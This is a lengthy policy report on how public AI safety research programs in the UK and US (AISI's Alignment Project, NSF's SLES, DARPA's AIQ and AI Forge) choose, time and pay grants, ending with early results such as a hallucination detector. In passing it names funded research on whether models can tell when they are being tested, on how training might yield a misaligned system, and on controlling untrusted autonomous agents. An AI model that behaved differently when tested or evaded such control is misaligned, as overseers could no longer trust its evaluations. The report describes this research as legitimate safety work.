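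UK AISI opened the Alignment Project to researchers of any nationality. Its *How to apply* lists universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams as eligible, subject to checks on their finances and legal status. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organization, so most doctoral students cannot lead a project, but they can be collaborators. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that AISI will usually pair independent researchers with an organization that can manage the grant. It directs companies towards venture capital, which they receive in exchange for equity.

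The Systemic Safety Grants required a project leader based in the UK and let up to 30 percent of the cost go to foreign partners. The UK requirement suits the subject, since a study of how AI might disrupt British hospitals needs people who know those hospitals, whereas a method for aligning a model is useful wherever its inventor lives. AISI also accepted businesses and civil society organizations, some of which know more than universities about how people use AI at work.

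DARPA allowed foreign organizations to apply to AIQ, subject to security and export rules. AI Forge is open only to US universities and military academies, and the lead investigator and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Someone working in the US on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, may serve as a technical lead but not as an investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs extra paperwork.

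A national security program has good reason to check who takes part, especially when participants will have access to advanced models and military officials. But AI Forge's citizenship rule does little to keep the findings from foreigners, because the program requires the work to qualify as "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. The rule probably keeps many young computer science professors from leading teams.

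#### One abstract per university

Each university may submit only one abstract to AI Forge per cycle, addressing a single challenge. With 129 participating institutions, the organizers would have at most 129 abstracts to read. The limit also gives a small university as many submissions as Carnegie Mellon or MIT. Researchers can join another university's bid without using their own university's submission.

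The limit of one abstract per university moves part of the selection into the universities, where outsiders cannot see it. A large computer science department might have a dozen good ideas, but an administrator has to choose one. If a university sends several abstracts by mistake, the organizers will evaluate only the first that meets the rules, which may not be the best.

DARPA and NSF had already taken this approach earlier in 2026, when they asked universities about their capabilities. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* told the university's researchers that they could not respond individually. The research office collected their information for a single reply from the university and did not promise to include everyone's. This process is likely to favor well-known laboratories, and newcomers from economics or psychology may not hear about it.

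### The first sift

NSF did not ask for a preliminary application for SLES, so every applicant wrote a full proposal. The project description could be up to 15 pages and had to include separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. Reviewers could judge complete ideas this way, but even unsuccessful teams had to write full proposals.

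UK AISI asks for much less at first. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the expression of interest to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on the deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also list up to five relevant publications or other research outputs. A mathematician who has never worked on AI can write this in a few days, which helps a program that wants newcomers.

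After an eligibility check, AISI's "research sponsors", who are experts assigned to proposals in their field, judge each application on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** does the project address the goals of the program?
- **Feasibility:** are the method, timetable and budget realistic?
- **Innovation:** does it go beyond small improvements to existing work?
- **Actionability:** will it produce something that others can use?
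- **Capacity:** does the team have the skills and resources to deliver?

An application has to pass all five criteria, so an outstanding idea cannot make up for a weak plan, as it could if reviewers added up the marks. This protects public money from projects that will never finish, but it may also exclude some of the speculative work that a new field needs. AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. But theorists will find it harder than software developers to describe the "clear, tangible outputs" that the actionability criterion requires.

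The capacity criterion also limits which newcomers are likely to get funding. AISI welcomes people who are just beginning to explore alignment, but it warned career changers that approval is less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. In practice, it seems to want experienced researchers who are new to alignment.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, instead managed the review for the first stage of AISI's Systemic Safety Grants. People outside AISI and the funders' parent body read the applications. AISI also reserved the option of using "partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. Funders that use this method typically accept the clearly strongest applications, reject the clearly weakest and draw lots among the rest, where reviewers often disagree. This gives little-known teams in the middle group the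 same chance as famous ones, though funders may find it awkward to explain to those who lose.

For AIQ, DARPA required a two-page abstract and answered each one in writing, with reasons. Only teams it encouraged could submit a full proposal. An AI Forge abstract can be up to five pages, and the program's governing council decides which teams go further.

### Full review and the final decision

For SLES, NSF's program officers normally chose three to ten outside experts to review each proposal. The reviewers judged the four special sections and applied the two criteria that NSF uses for all proposals, "intellectual merit" (the potential to advance knowledge) and "broader impacts" (the potential to benefit society). The program officer considered their advice and made a recommendation to a division director. The reviewers had no vote on the award, but their written opinions remained on file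 even if the program officer disagreed with them. NSF sent applicants the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of its decision.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) selects Alignment Project proposals in two stages. A research sponsor works with each shortlisted team for several weeks on the research question, methods, risks and budget, and checks the full application before the team submits it. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assess the proposals. Sponsors cannot sit on the final panel, a rule meant to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have spent weeks improving a proposal tend to want it to succeed. Most unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback. The Challenge Fund also has two stages and research sponsors, according to AISI.

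The AI Security Institute told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their ideas and apply again in a later round, but it has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

DARPA ranked scientific and technical merit first among its three criteria for AIQ proposals, followed by contribution to DARPA's mission and whether the costs were realistic. It discouraged applicants from proposing safe ideas and junior staff to cut costs. The agency had already set the hypothesis, the technical areas and the numerical targets, so reviewers were choosing among ways to carry out one plan.

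When a single manager plans a program, as at DARPA and ARIA, the projects can be designed to fit together. In AIQ, for example, the theorists have to produce software that the evaluators can test. Peer review tends to produce a looser collection of projects. But if the program manager's premise is wrong, all the projects may fail for the same reason, while a looser collection is more likely to contain something that works.

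AI Forge's governing council chooses the winners after a "Pitch Day", when the remaining teams present their projects. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, negotiates the agreements. Live questions can expose flaws that weren't obvious in a written plan, but confident speakers also have an advantage. The program's website lists 13 government sponsors but not the council's members, so applicants can't tell from it whether scientists, military officials or company employees will judge them.

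| Program | Who may lead | First sift | Full review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | US universities, colleges and nonprofit research organizations | Check that the proposal is complete | Usually three to ten outside experts | NSF |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Researchers at eligible UK organizations | Outside reviewers, possibly with a partial lottery | Expert panel | AISI |
| Alignment Project | Researchers of any nationality with a host organization | AISI's research sponsors | Expert reviewers and a panel without the sponsors | Selection board; each backer may also use its own criteria |
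| AIQ | US and foreign organizations | DARPA, from a two-page abstract | Three ranked criteria | DARPA |
| AI Forge | Citizens and permanent residents at US universities and military academies | The university, then the governing council | Pitch Day | Governing council |

### The Alignment Project's success rate

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, or under 13 percent, and funded 60, which was under 8 percent of all applications and 59 percent of those shortlisted.

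AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first sift and only 41 later, so around 94 percent of the rejections were based on roughly 1,200 words per application. The sift saved researchers a lot of time, because if everyone had had to write a full proposal, at least 740 teams would have written one without winning a grant. But any mistakes in the sift mattered far more than mistakes by the final panel.

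The shortlist is better evidence of unmet demand than the low success rate. A short form also attracts weak applications, so the hundreds of projects AISI turned away were not necessarily good. At the average grant of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. Some of the 60 winners therefore probably got grants only because more money came later.

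#### Who won

The UK government says the winners came from eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 other countries received nothing. The concentration of alignment researchers in a few countries probably explains much of this pattern. Canada's decision to reserve its contribution for Canadian research also affected where the money went.

The range of subjects is wider. AISI lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. Besides the economists Bergemann and Morris, the winners include:

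- **LawZero**, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- **Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli** of Stanford, who are trying to make the outcome of a model's training more predictable.
- **Benjamin Van Roy**, also at Stanford, who is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.
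- **John Duchi**, a Stanford statistician working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on the data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
- **Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping** of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, who study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes Van Roy's and Duchi's projects. With Silverstein and Ganguli's, Stanford has at least three of the 60 projects, and 466 institutions applied. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's grant will support five full-time researchers for two years, according to its *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*.

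The list suggests that the call reached beyond the usual AI safety organizations, at least to economists and statisticians, though many of these newcomers to alignment were already prominent in their own fields. AISI was more successful at broadening the range of subjects than at spreading the money across countries, perhaps partly because of the capacity criterion.

### Influence from AI companies

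Some of the companies that build advanced AI helped fund the Alignment Project or write the agenda for AI Forge. They might steer money towards research that helps their products, or away from research that would embarrass them.

OpenAI says its grant does not "influence the existing process" at the Alignment Project. The timing supports this for the first round, because AISI had written its criteria and collected the applications months before OpenAI announced the grant.

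AISI's guidance is less reassuring, because it lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This would allow a company to favor research that suits its business, although a backer can reasonably ask what its money will fund, and Canada's restriction is a harmless use of this freedom. OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI, not Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which had backed the project since its launch. AISI could clear up much of this by publishing which backers scored applications and whether their scores changed any decisions.

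The known winners don't look like projects that AI companies would have picked. LawZero, for example, trains the part of its system that checks hypotheses to have as little agency as possible, while the leading companies are selling AI agents. But LawZero's grant is only one of 60, and nobody outside the process can tell which projects the companies would have favored.

NSF set clearer limits on its private partners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the SLES review and read unattributed reviews, but NSF ran the process and made the awards. The two partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. Such rules protect applicants from favoritism, but they don't remove a donor's influence over the subject of the program. NSF wrote that SLES built on the "joint goals" of all three partners.

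With AI Forge, the companies' influence came at that earlier stage. DARPA says the January workshop reached consensus on the challenges, so a topic that several companies strongly opposed would probably have had little chance. Still, the final list includes challenges that could work against their interests. One challenge is to find ways to trace an AI system's failures without access to its internals, which would help outsiders hold a developer accountable. The challenge on sandboxes assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy. The companies also know how their systems fail in use, so a list drawn up without them would probably have been less well informed.

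Advisers can have conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists Bengio among the experts who guide the Alignment Project, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the initial screening onwards, and advising on a research agenda is different from choosing grants. Excluding every adviser's organization would also harm such a small field, since it would rule out Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as LawZero. But it would be reasonable for AISI to say who stepped aside from which decisions.

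### Old research under a new name

A broad scope may reward researchers for describing their existing work as alignment research. AISI comes close to inviting this by encouraging applications from anyone who sees "connections" between their research and AISI's goals.

Silverstein and Ganguli's project concerns optimizers, the programs that train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings to reduce its errors. Many combinations of settings can fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimizers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had already developed an optimizer whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The new project will test it on a meaningful scale and examine whether researchers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions.

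The optimizer therefore existed before the grant. The project will also investigate whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. NSF's rules for SLES would exclude that work if it were the whole project. Whether training can be steered towards aligned models is a real safety question, and the case for the grant depends on how much of the work addresses it.

Ganguli's interest in alignment, however, predates AISI's offer of funding. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million in alignment funding. This long interest makes pure opportunism less likely, though it doesn't show that every project is relevant.

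Programs also recruit from other fields largely to reuse existing ideas. Bergemann and Morris brought established economic tools to their project, where one of their new questions is how an AI system's behavior could depend on what its developer chooses to have it remember or forget. No employer can make that choice for a human worker. Applying an existing method to a new question can be good value because the public has already paid for much of the method's development.

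The danger is greatest when a project would look the same without any mention of safety. NSF's required sections made such proposals easier to spot, because applicants had to define the safety property and explain how they would test for it. DARPA's numerical targets for AIQ serve a similar purpose. AISI relied more on the judgment of its sponsors, who helped shortlisted teams explain more clearly how their research would lead to safer systems. This help can improve the research or just make the explanation more convincing.

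### Coaching and the institute's own agenda

A research sponsor can influence a project by judging the first application, advising on the full one and, typically, holding monthly calls with the team after the award. Applicants want the money, so they have good reason to accept the sponsor's suggestions, including those that bring the project closer to the institute's interests.

AISI's main safeguard is to keep sponsors off the final panel, but that panel made only 41 of the roughly 740 rejections. The other applications were rejected earlier, either in the eligibility checks or when sponsors assessed quality. If sponsors tended to favor familiar ideas, most of the effect would have occurred before the panel saw any applications. The panel also only has to be independent of the sponsors assigned to the projects, not of AISI itself.

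There are still good arguments for coaching. Experienced applicants already know how to write a convincing proposal, and wealthy universities employ people to help them. A sponsor gives some of the same help to an economist or a small nonprofit, and can warn a team that someone has already tried its idea. Peer reviewers usually point out such problems too late for the applicant to fix them in that round.

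The winners' subjects also suggest that the sponsors did not simply choose people whose work resembles their own. LawZero brought its own agenda, and economic theory is quite different from the AI model testing AISI is best known for. But AISI had invited economists and theorists because it thought others underrated their fields, so choosing them was part of its agenda. The applicants most likely to have been rejected are those who disagree with AISI about what matters, and rejected proposals are not public.

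AISI has already used a procedure that would reduce this risk in the Systemic Safety Grants, where outsiders did the first sift and AISI made the final selection from the applications that an expert panel had recommended. The Alignment Project could do something similar and keep the coaching by letting outside reviewers choose the shortlist before it assigns sponsors. A simpler check would be to have outsiders reread a random sample of the rejected applications, without knowing the sponsors' verdicts, and see how many they would have shortlisted.

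## How long it takes from call to award

Extra checks on rejected applications would make applicants wait longer, and they already wait for months. The length of the wait depends on which of four periods are counted. The first is the time a funder takes to prepare a call, often after a minister has announced the money. The application window then runs from the opening of the call to the deadline. Time to award runs from the deadline to a signed agreement, and the payment lag runs from that agreement to the recipient's first payment. A program can be quick in one period and slow in another.

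Funders seldom publish the dates of signed agreements. The usual substitute is the date they announce the winners, but a press office may hold the news for a suitable event. That delay does little harm to a research team, whereas a late decision can mean that the person the team hoped to hire has taken another job.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, and gave applicants 42 days. Its published timetable for the rest of the process was ambitious:

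| Date | Step | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Deadline for expressions of interest | 0 |
| September 17 | Results of the first sift | 7 |
| October 15 | Full applications due | 35 |
| November 5 to 19 | Funding decisions | 56 to 70 |
| November 26 | Latest start for a team that received its agreement on November 5 | 77 |
| December 26 | End of that team's first month of work | 107 |
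| February 20, 2026 | Public announcement of the winners | 163 |

The dates in late November and December follow from UK AISI's terms. A successful team had a week to sign its agreement and was to hold its first meeting within two weeks of signing. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so even the earliest teams could expect no money before the end of December, five months after the launch.

The week planned for the first sift looks very short, because AISI would have had to judge over 110 applications a day to get through more than 800. Its staff could start reading before the deadline, but applicants tend to submit at the last moment. AISI wrote the timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and the sift may have taken longer than planned.

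It is harder to tell whether the decisions came on time. The UK government announced the 60 winners 93 days after the last planned decision date. But it did so on the closing day of the AI Impact Summit in India, together with the new money from OpenAI and Microsoft, and ministers had an obvious reason to save the news for the summit. Some applicants may have heard in November and started work before Christmas, in which case their wait was shorter than the 163 days.

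Other winners probably waited until the new year, because AISI could not make firm offers to the teams that depended on OpenAI's contribution until it could count on the money. OpenAI may have committed privately before February, so the date of those offers is uncertain. The grantees' start dates would be better evidence than the press release. Until someone collects them, 163 days is best read as the time to the public announcement, and the time to award probably varied considerably among the 60 projects.

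### AISI's two smaller funds

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) announced the Systemic Safety Grants on May 22, 2024, but applications did not open until October 15, 146 days later. The institute later dropped "fast" from the program's name.

The planned schedule was quick once the call opened. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, applications closed on November 26, 2024, after a 42-day window. The institute intended to make final decisions by mid-January, about 50 days after the deadline, and wanted projects ready to start on February 5, 2025, 71 days after the deadline. The planned start was 259 days after the first notice, and more than half of that time passed before the call opened.

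More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The plan allowed about three weeks for this. Shortlisted teams then had until January 9, including the Christmas period, to supply a detailed budget and the information needed for checks on their organizations. Asking only shortlisted teams for detailed budgets saved more than 200 unsuccessful teams the work, but it also put the paperwork in the busiest part of the timetable.

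The institute probably announced the 20 winners between February and June 12, 2025, 67 to 198 days after the deadline. The announcement uses the name AI Security Institute, which dates from February 2025, and the institute described the projects as "currently in the delivery period" on a page that was still inviting people to a June 12 webinar. The announcement could have come anywhere from a week to four months after the planned start, but the projects may still have started on time.

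The Challenge Fund, which opened on March 5, 2025, has no common deadline, so the timeline for each applicant starts on the day they submit. Researchers can apply when their idea is ready, and AISI avoids receiving hundreds of submissions at once. AISI promised to judge an expression of interest within two to four weeks. It expected the full application to take about two more weeks, and promised a decision within another four. An applicant who keeps to that pace would wait at most ten weeks for a decision, then need time to sign the agreement and wait up to two weeks for the first meeting. Checking whether AISI kept these promises would require the dates of individual grants.

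### NSF's program

The longest delay in SLES seems to have come before the call was issued. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the call followed "a year of negotiation". This single phrase, given without dates, deserves only moderate confidence, but it is plausible because NSF had to agree with two private partners on a subject and on what the partners could see and do during the review.

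NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023, with a first deadline of May 26. This 88-day window was more than twice as long as AISI's, but applicants had to write a complete proposal rather than a short form. The second deadline was January 16, 2024, so a team that wasn't ready in May had to wait almost eight months.

NSF planned to spend half the program's budget in fiscal 2023, which ended on September 30, 127 days after the first deadline. If it kept to that plan, the first 11 teams received their awards within about four months of the deadline. NSF generally aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months, so SLES was probably somewhat faster than usual for the agency. NSF's public database lists a date for each award, which is a better guide to timing than the date of any news story about the program.

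By these figures, about 19 months passed between the start of the negotiations and the first awards, and NSF spent only about four of those months judging proposals.

### DARPA and AI Forge

DARPA briefed potential applicants to its GARD program on February 6, 2019, and posted the call on February 12. It asked for abstracts by February 26 (two weeks after the call) and full proposals by April 11 (58 days after the call).

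The wait after the deadline seems to have been much longer. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced on April 9, 2020, 364 days after the deadline, that they would lead a GARD team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel and Georgia Tech join DARPA program to thwart attacks* (2020). Companies often sign a contract well before they publicize it, so the actual wait was probably shorter, and this is only one team. Even if half of the 364 days was a delay in publicity, GARD took longer to make this award than NSF probably took for SLES.

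AI Forge is DARPA's attempt to be faster. In an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, its program manager, Marge (2026), contrasted "multi-year, rigid government procurement" with AI Forge's "6-month venture cycles". Six months is roughly the interval between calls, and the projects themselves last 12 months.

The White House asked for the program in its July 2025 Action Plan. DARPA held a workshop with AI companies and defense officials in January 2026, and on June 1, more than ten months after the plan, it asked universities to describe their capabilities. Universities had 21 days to answer, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

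The process then sped up. The first cycle had closed by August 27, according to GovSignals, which operates the forum's website. The whole application window therefore fit into the 66 days after the June deadline, when many professors are away for the summer. Each university also had to pick its single abstract in that time.

No winners were public by late November. A copy of the GovSignals site from November 25 listed nine challenges for the second cycle but no projects from the first, at least 90 days after applications closed. It still listed October 23 as the release date for the next schedule. DARPA may have told the winning universities privately, or posted the schedule where only forum members can see it. But as far as the public evidence shows, 16 months after the Action Plan the government had not named anyone to work on the original agenda, which it had already revised.

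The program accounts can be compared if one keeps in mind how different their end dates are:

| Program | Application window | Time from deadline to award | Evidence for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 42 days | 56 to 70 days planned; 163 to the announcement | Government press release |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 42 days | About 50 days planned; probably 67 to 198 to the announcement | The institute's change of name and a notice of a later webinar |
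| Challenge Fund | No common deadline | Up to 70 days promised | AISI's timetable |
| SLES, first deadline | 88 days | Up to 127 days, if NSF kept to its plan | End of the fiscal year |
| GARD | 58 days | 364 days | One team's publicity |
| AI Forge, first cycle | At most 66 days | Over 90 days, with no public winners | The forum's website |

### Where the time goes

Preparation took longer than judging in at least two of these programs. Preparing took about a year for SLES and five months for the Systemic Safety Grants, while AI Forge took more than ten months just to reach its request for information. Faster review would not have shortened this stage, but a funder that runs regular rounds can reuse its rules and forms, so most of the delay should fall on the first round. This is a good argument for AI Forge's repeated cycles, provided they keep to a schedule.

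The Alignment Project planned four weeks after the deadline for shortlisted teams to work with their research sponsors, then three to five weeks for the final decision. The work with sponsors took up about half of the planned time. AISI could have decided sooner by cutting that stage, but applicants would have lost help, especially the inexperienced ones.

**Due diligence**, the checks on a recipient's finances and legal status, is probably slower when applicants are foreign or new to public funding. The Alignment Project invited both. UK AISI planned to make these checks during the initial screening, which catches problems early but means checking hundreds of teams that will not get a grant. For the Systemic Safety Grants, the AI Safety Institute collected the information only from teams that had passed screening. This takes less work in total, but any problems are found close to the planned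 start.

Negotiating contract terms can take longer than the scientific review if lawyers on both sides want changes. AISI avoids this by refusing to negotiate its funding agreement. Officially, a university's legal office has a week to accept the terms or lose the grant. This saves the funder time, but it is hard on an institution whose own rules, such as those on intellectual property, conflict with the agreement.

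AISI allows the other funders of the Alignment Project to issue their own terms, so two teams in the same round may sign quite different agreements. If two funders share the cost of one project, the team may also need both signatures before it can safely hire anyone. Private and foreign money made the fund larger but may well have slowed it down.

AI Forge has more layers of contracting. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, which then needs its own subcontract with any second university on its team. AI Forge tells applicants to have procedures ready for these subcontracts. It also requires basic cybersecurity protections for government information, which some universities are still putting in place.

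A university may name foreign researchers in its abstract without approval, but they need approval before they can take part in the pitch phase. Each must complete a government form and upload two identity documents. The rule also covers permanent residents, who may lead teams. Only a team's leaders may present on Pitch Day, so a late approval could keep a leader from presenting. Starting the checks when the abstract arrives, rather than after the government has picked the finalists, would reduce that risk.

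AISI has published its plan for the Alignment Project but no account of how the plan was carried out, so it is unclear how much each of these steps contributed to the 163 days. The number of applications, the late funding and the date of the summit could each have added several weeks. A short table of planned and actual dates would show later programs which step ran late.

### Payment in arrears

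AISI pays in arrears, against monthly reports on milestones, so a small organization still has to wait for money after signing the agreement. A nonprofit with a one-year grant of £200,000 would spend about £16,700 a month. If the first payment arrived a month after the first report, the nonprofit would have to cover about £33,000 in salaries and other costs before receiving anything. For a one-year grant of £450,000, the average for the Alignment Project, it would have to cover £75,000.

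The gap remains after the first payment because each later payment covers work the team has already paid for, so the nonprofit needs that much spare money for the whole year. If it misses a milestone and AISI withholds a payment, the nonprofit needs enough to cover another month's costs.

A university can cover such sums from other income. A new nonprofit with little in the bank may have to borrow, hire later than planned or ask staff to wait for their pay. The terms therefore favor established institutions even if the selection does not, which is a problem for a program meant to bring in new people. Independent researchers may find this easier than small nonprofits do, because their host organization may be able to cover the gap.

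Paying grants in arrears protects taxpayers. If a project collapses in its third month, the government has paid for at most two months of work and does not have to recover money from an organization that may no longer exist. AISI allows one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It decides these individually and writes the payment into the funding agreement, so a nonprofit that needs an advance has to ask for it before signing.

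AISI could make such advances routine for organizations below a certain size. Advancing two months' costs would put about £33,000 of a £200,000 grant at risk, and AISI could recover the money by paying less in the final months. That seems a small risk to take for a wider choice of recipients.

NSF made its SLES awards as standard grants, committing the full sum at the start instead of deciding each year whether to continue. This gives a university the confidence to take on a doctoral student for several years. Universities generally pay for their own travel to AI Forge's Pitch Day, whether or not they win an award. They can present online, but the program strongly encourages them to attend in person.

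### The pace of AI

Whether a five-month delay matters depends on how much changes in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

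At that rate, the time horizon grows about 1.6-fold in 70 days, the longest wait that AISI planned for the Alignment Project. It grows 2.8-fold in 163 days and tenfold in a year. If a team applied on September 10, 2025, started on the day of the announcement and worked for a year, models could by then handle tasks some 28 times as long as when it applied. With a decision after 70 days and an immediate start, the figure would be about 16.

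These are illustrations, since nobody knows whether the rate will hold, and the time horizon measures only one kind of ability. But they suggest that the length of the project matters more than that of the review. At that rate, the time horizon would change tenfold during a one-year project even if the funding decision were instant. Shorter grants are not an obvious answer, because a researcher moving from economics or mathematics needs time to learn the field.

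The harm from delay depends on the research. A study of how to bypass a particular model's safeguards may be out of date before the first payment arrives. A theorem about how a weak supervisor can check a stronger system still holds when a new model comes out, and better models may help to prove it. Slow public funders therefore have a reason to favour theory and general methods, as the Alignment Project partly did, and to leave urgent tests of new models to in-house staff, who need no grant agreement.

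Private funders can be quicker. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution became public only a month after the nonprofit's founding. The comparison is not quite fair, because talks may have started before the organization formally existed, and its leader was already well known in the field. Coefficient Giving also had no duty to invite competitors or treat hundreds of applicants alike. A public call takes longer partly because it is open to applicants the funder doesn't know. A philanthropist might never have noticed the economists and statisticians among AISI's winners.

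AI Forge tries to keep up with new models by changing its challenges between cycles. Marge told the August audience that new models no longer arrive just "once a year", and listed seven notable systems from 2025 and early 2026. Five of them appeared between the Action Plan and the June request for information. The second cycle includes a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own, a subject that had no separate challenge in the first.

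Revising the agenda helps future applicants but not the teams already at work, who need permission to change their plans. Tying payments to milestones makes those changes harder. If a new model solves a team's problem in the third month, it makes sense to move on to a harder one, but the agreement may still tie the next payment to the old deliverable. AISI's research sponsors are well placed to notice this in their monthly calls. They can help only if the funder lets them revise the milestones as quickly as the research changes.

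## What the NSF and UK grants have produced

Funders learn what a team has delivered from milestone reports, which the public seldom sees. Outsiders have to look for papers and software, and then find out whether anyone uses them. Results can be outputs, adoption or effects. An output is something the project made, such as a paper or a tool. Adoption means that someone outside the project uses it, and an effect means that an AI system is safer because of the research. Funders tend to report outputs because they are the easiest to count, but outputs that nobody uses do not make AI systems safer.

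### How to trace results

NSF grants are the easiest to trace because researchers must acknowledge them in anything they publish from the work. Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a guide for people working under one NSF grant, gives the standard sentence. It includes the award number, and a variant adds "in part" for work with other sources of money. A search can then go as follows:

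1. Find the award number in NSF's award database, or all the numbers if several universities share the project.
2. Enter the number in the NSF Public Access Repository, a public collection of papers from NSF-supported research, and then in a general search engine for papers, which may find others.
3. Compare each paper with the summary of the award, because a professor with several grants may thank all of them.
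4. Once the grant has ended, look for the project outcomes report, a short public summary that the recipients write.
5. If a paper comes with code, check whether people outside the team use it in their own papers or products.

An acknowledgement shows that the researchers linked some of the work to the grant, but not that the work would not have happened without it. Suppose SLES pays half of a doctoral student's salary and a military grant pays the rest. Without SLES, the professor might have found the money elsewhere and published the same paper a few months later, or the student might have worked on something unrelated to safety, and the acknowledgement doesn't show which.

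Dates help a little in judging whether a grant led to a paper. If a paper comes out two months after an award begins, the team almost certainly started the research earlier. A change of direction is better evidence, such as a control engineer publishing on language models for the first time after winning a grant to study them.

Some authors forget to mention an award, and software often has no acknowledgement, so a count of papers by award number can miss some of what a grant paid for. It can also include work that would have happened without the grant.

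British results take more effort to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the people, institutions and titles of its Systemic Safety projects but no grant numbers, so a reader has to search by name. Because AISI is part of a government department, anyone can request its final reports under the Freedom of Information Act, though the department may withhold some material, but Parliament exempted ARIA from that law.

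### The first SLES projects

SLES has had the longest to produce results, since NSF probably made its first awards by the end of September 2023. NSF listed 11 projects, which fall into five themes:

| Theme | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike anything in training |
| | Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Keep learned controls for power systems safe during rare events |
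| Supervision during use | Princeton | Watch self-driving cars and home robots, and intervene when necessary |
| | Illinois and South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes |
| | Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Balance the risk of gathering new data against the benefit of learning from it |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to systems that learn by trial and error |
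| | Pennsylvania | Do the same for systems that also have to interpret what they perceive |
| Testing and verification | Virginia | Find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve it |
| | Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta | Establish whether an autonomous system is safe, and how safe |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Develop mathematically sound checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
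| | UCLA and Illinois | Verify and enforce limits on AI that generates sequences, such as text |

Most of these projects concern machines that move or control equipment. The Illinois and South Carolina team, for example, is working on a version of Simplex, an established design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable one gets close to danger. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, expected the work to affect transportation, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure. According to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the Nebraska and Augusta project will assess a system's safety with both a yes-or-no verdict and a quantitative one.

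The University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the 11 projects. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) names Nikolai Matni and George Pappas as the developers of the project on balancing risk and learning. By February 2025, Matni was presenting a theoretical result that "domain randomization" needs relatively little data to control an unknown system. The method trains a controller on many slightly different simulations so that it can cope with the real machine.

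Work by SLES investigators includes detecting false statements by language models and proving properties of neural networks.

### Detecting false answers

Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu lead the Wisconsin project. Their slides, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), start with a driving model that encounters an unfamiliar object, labels it a billboard with 95 percent confidence and classifies it as safe to continue. Two of the project's three parts deal with learning from messy real-world data, either before or during use. The third concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

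Language models have a similar problem, called hallucination, when they state falsehoods fluently. Developers can train a detector to catch these falsehoods, but training normally requires thousands of answers that people have marked true or false. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) proposes a way to train the detector with unmarked answers, which any chatbot produces in large numbers.

HaloScope uses the model's internal state. While a model processes an answer, it represents the text as a long list of numbers. HaloScope collects one such list for each answer, subtracts the average and finds the few directions in which the answers differ most. It then gives answer *i* the score

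ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

where fᵢ is the answer's list of numbers, v₁ to vₖ are the main directions and σⱼ is the weight of each direction. An answer that lies far from the average along these directions gets a high score. HaloScope provisionally treats high-scoring answers as false and the rest as true, and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.

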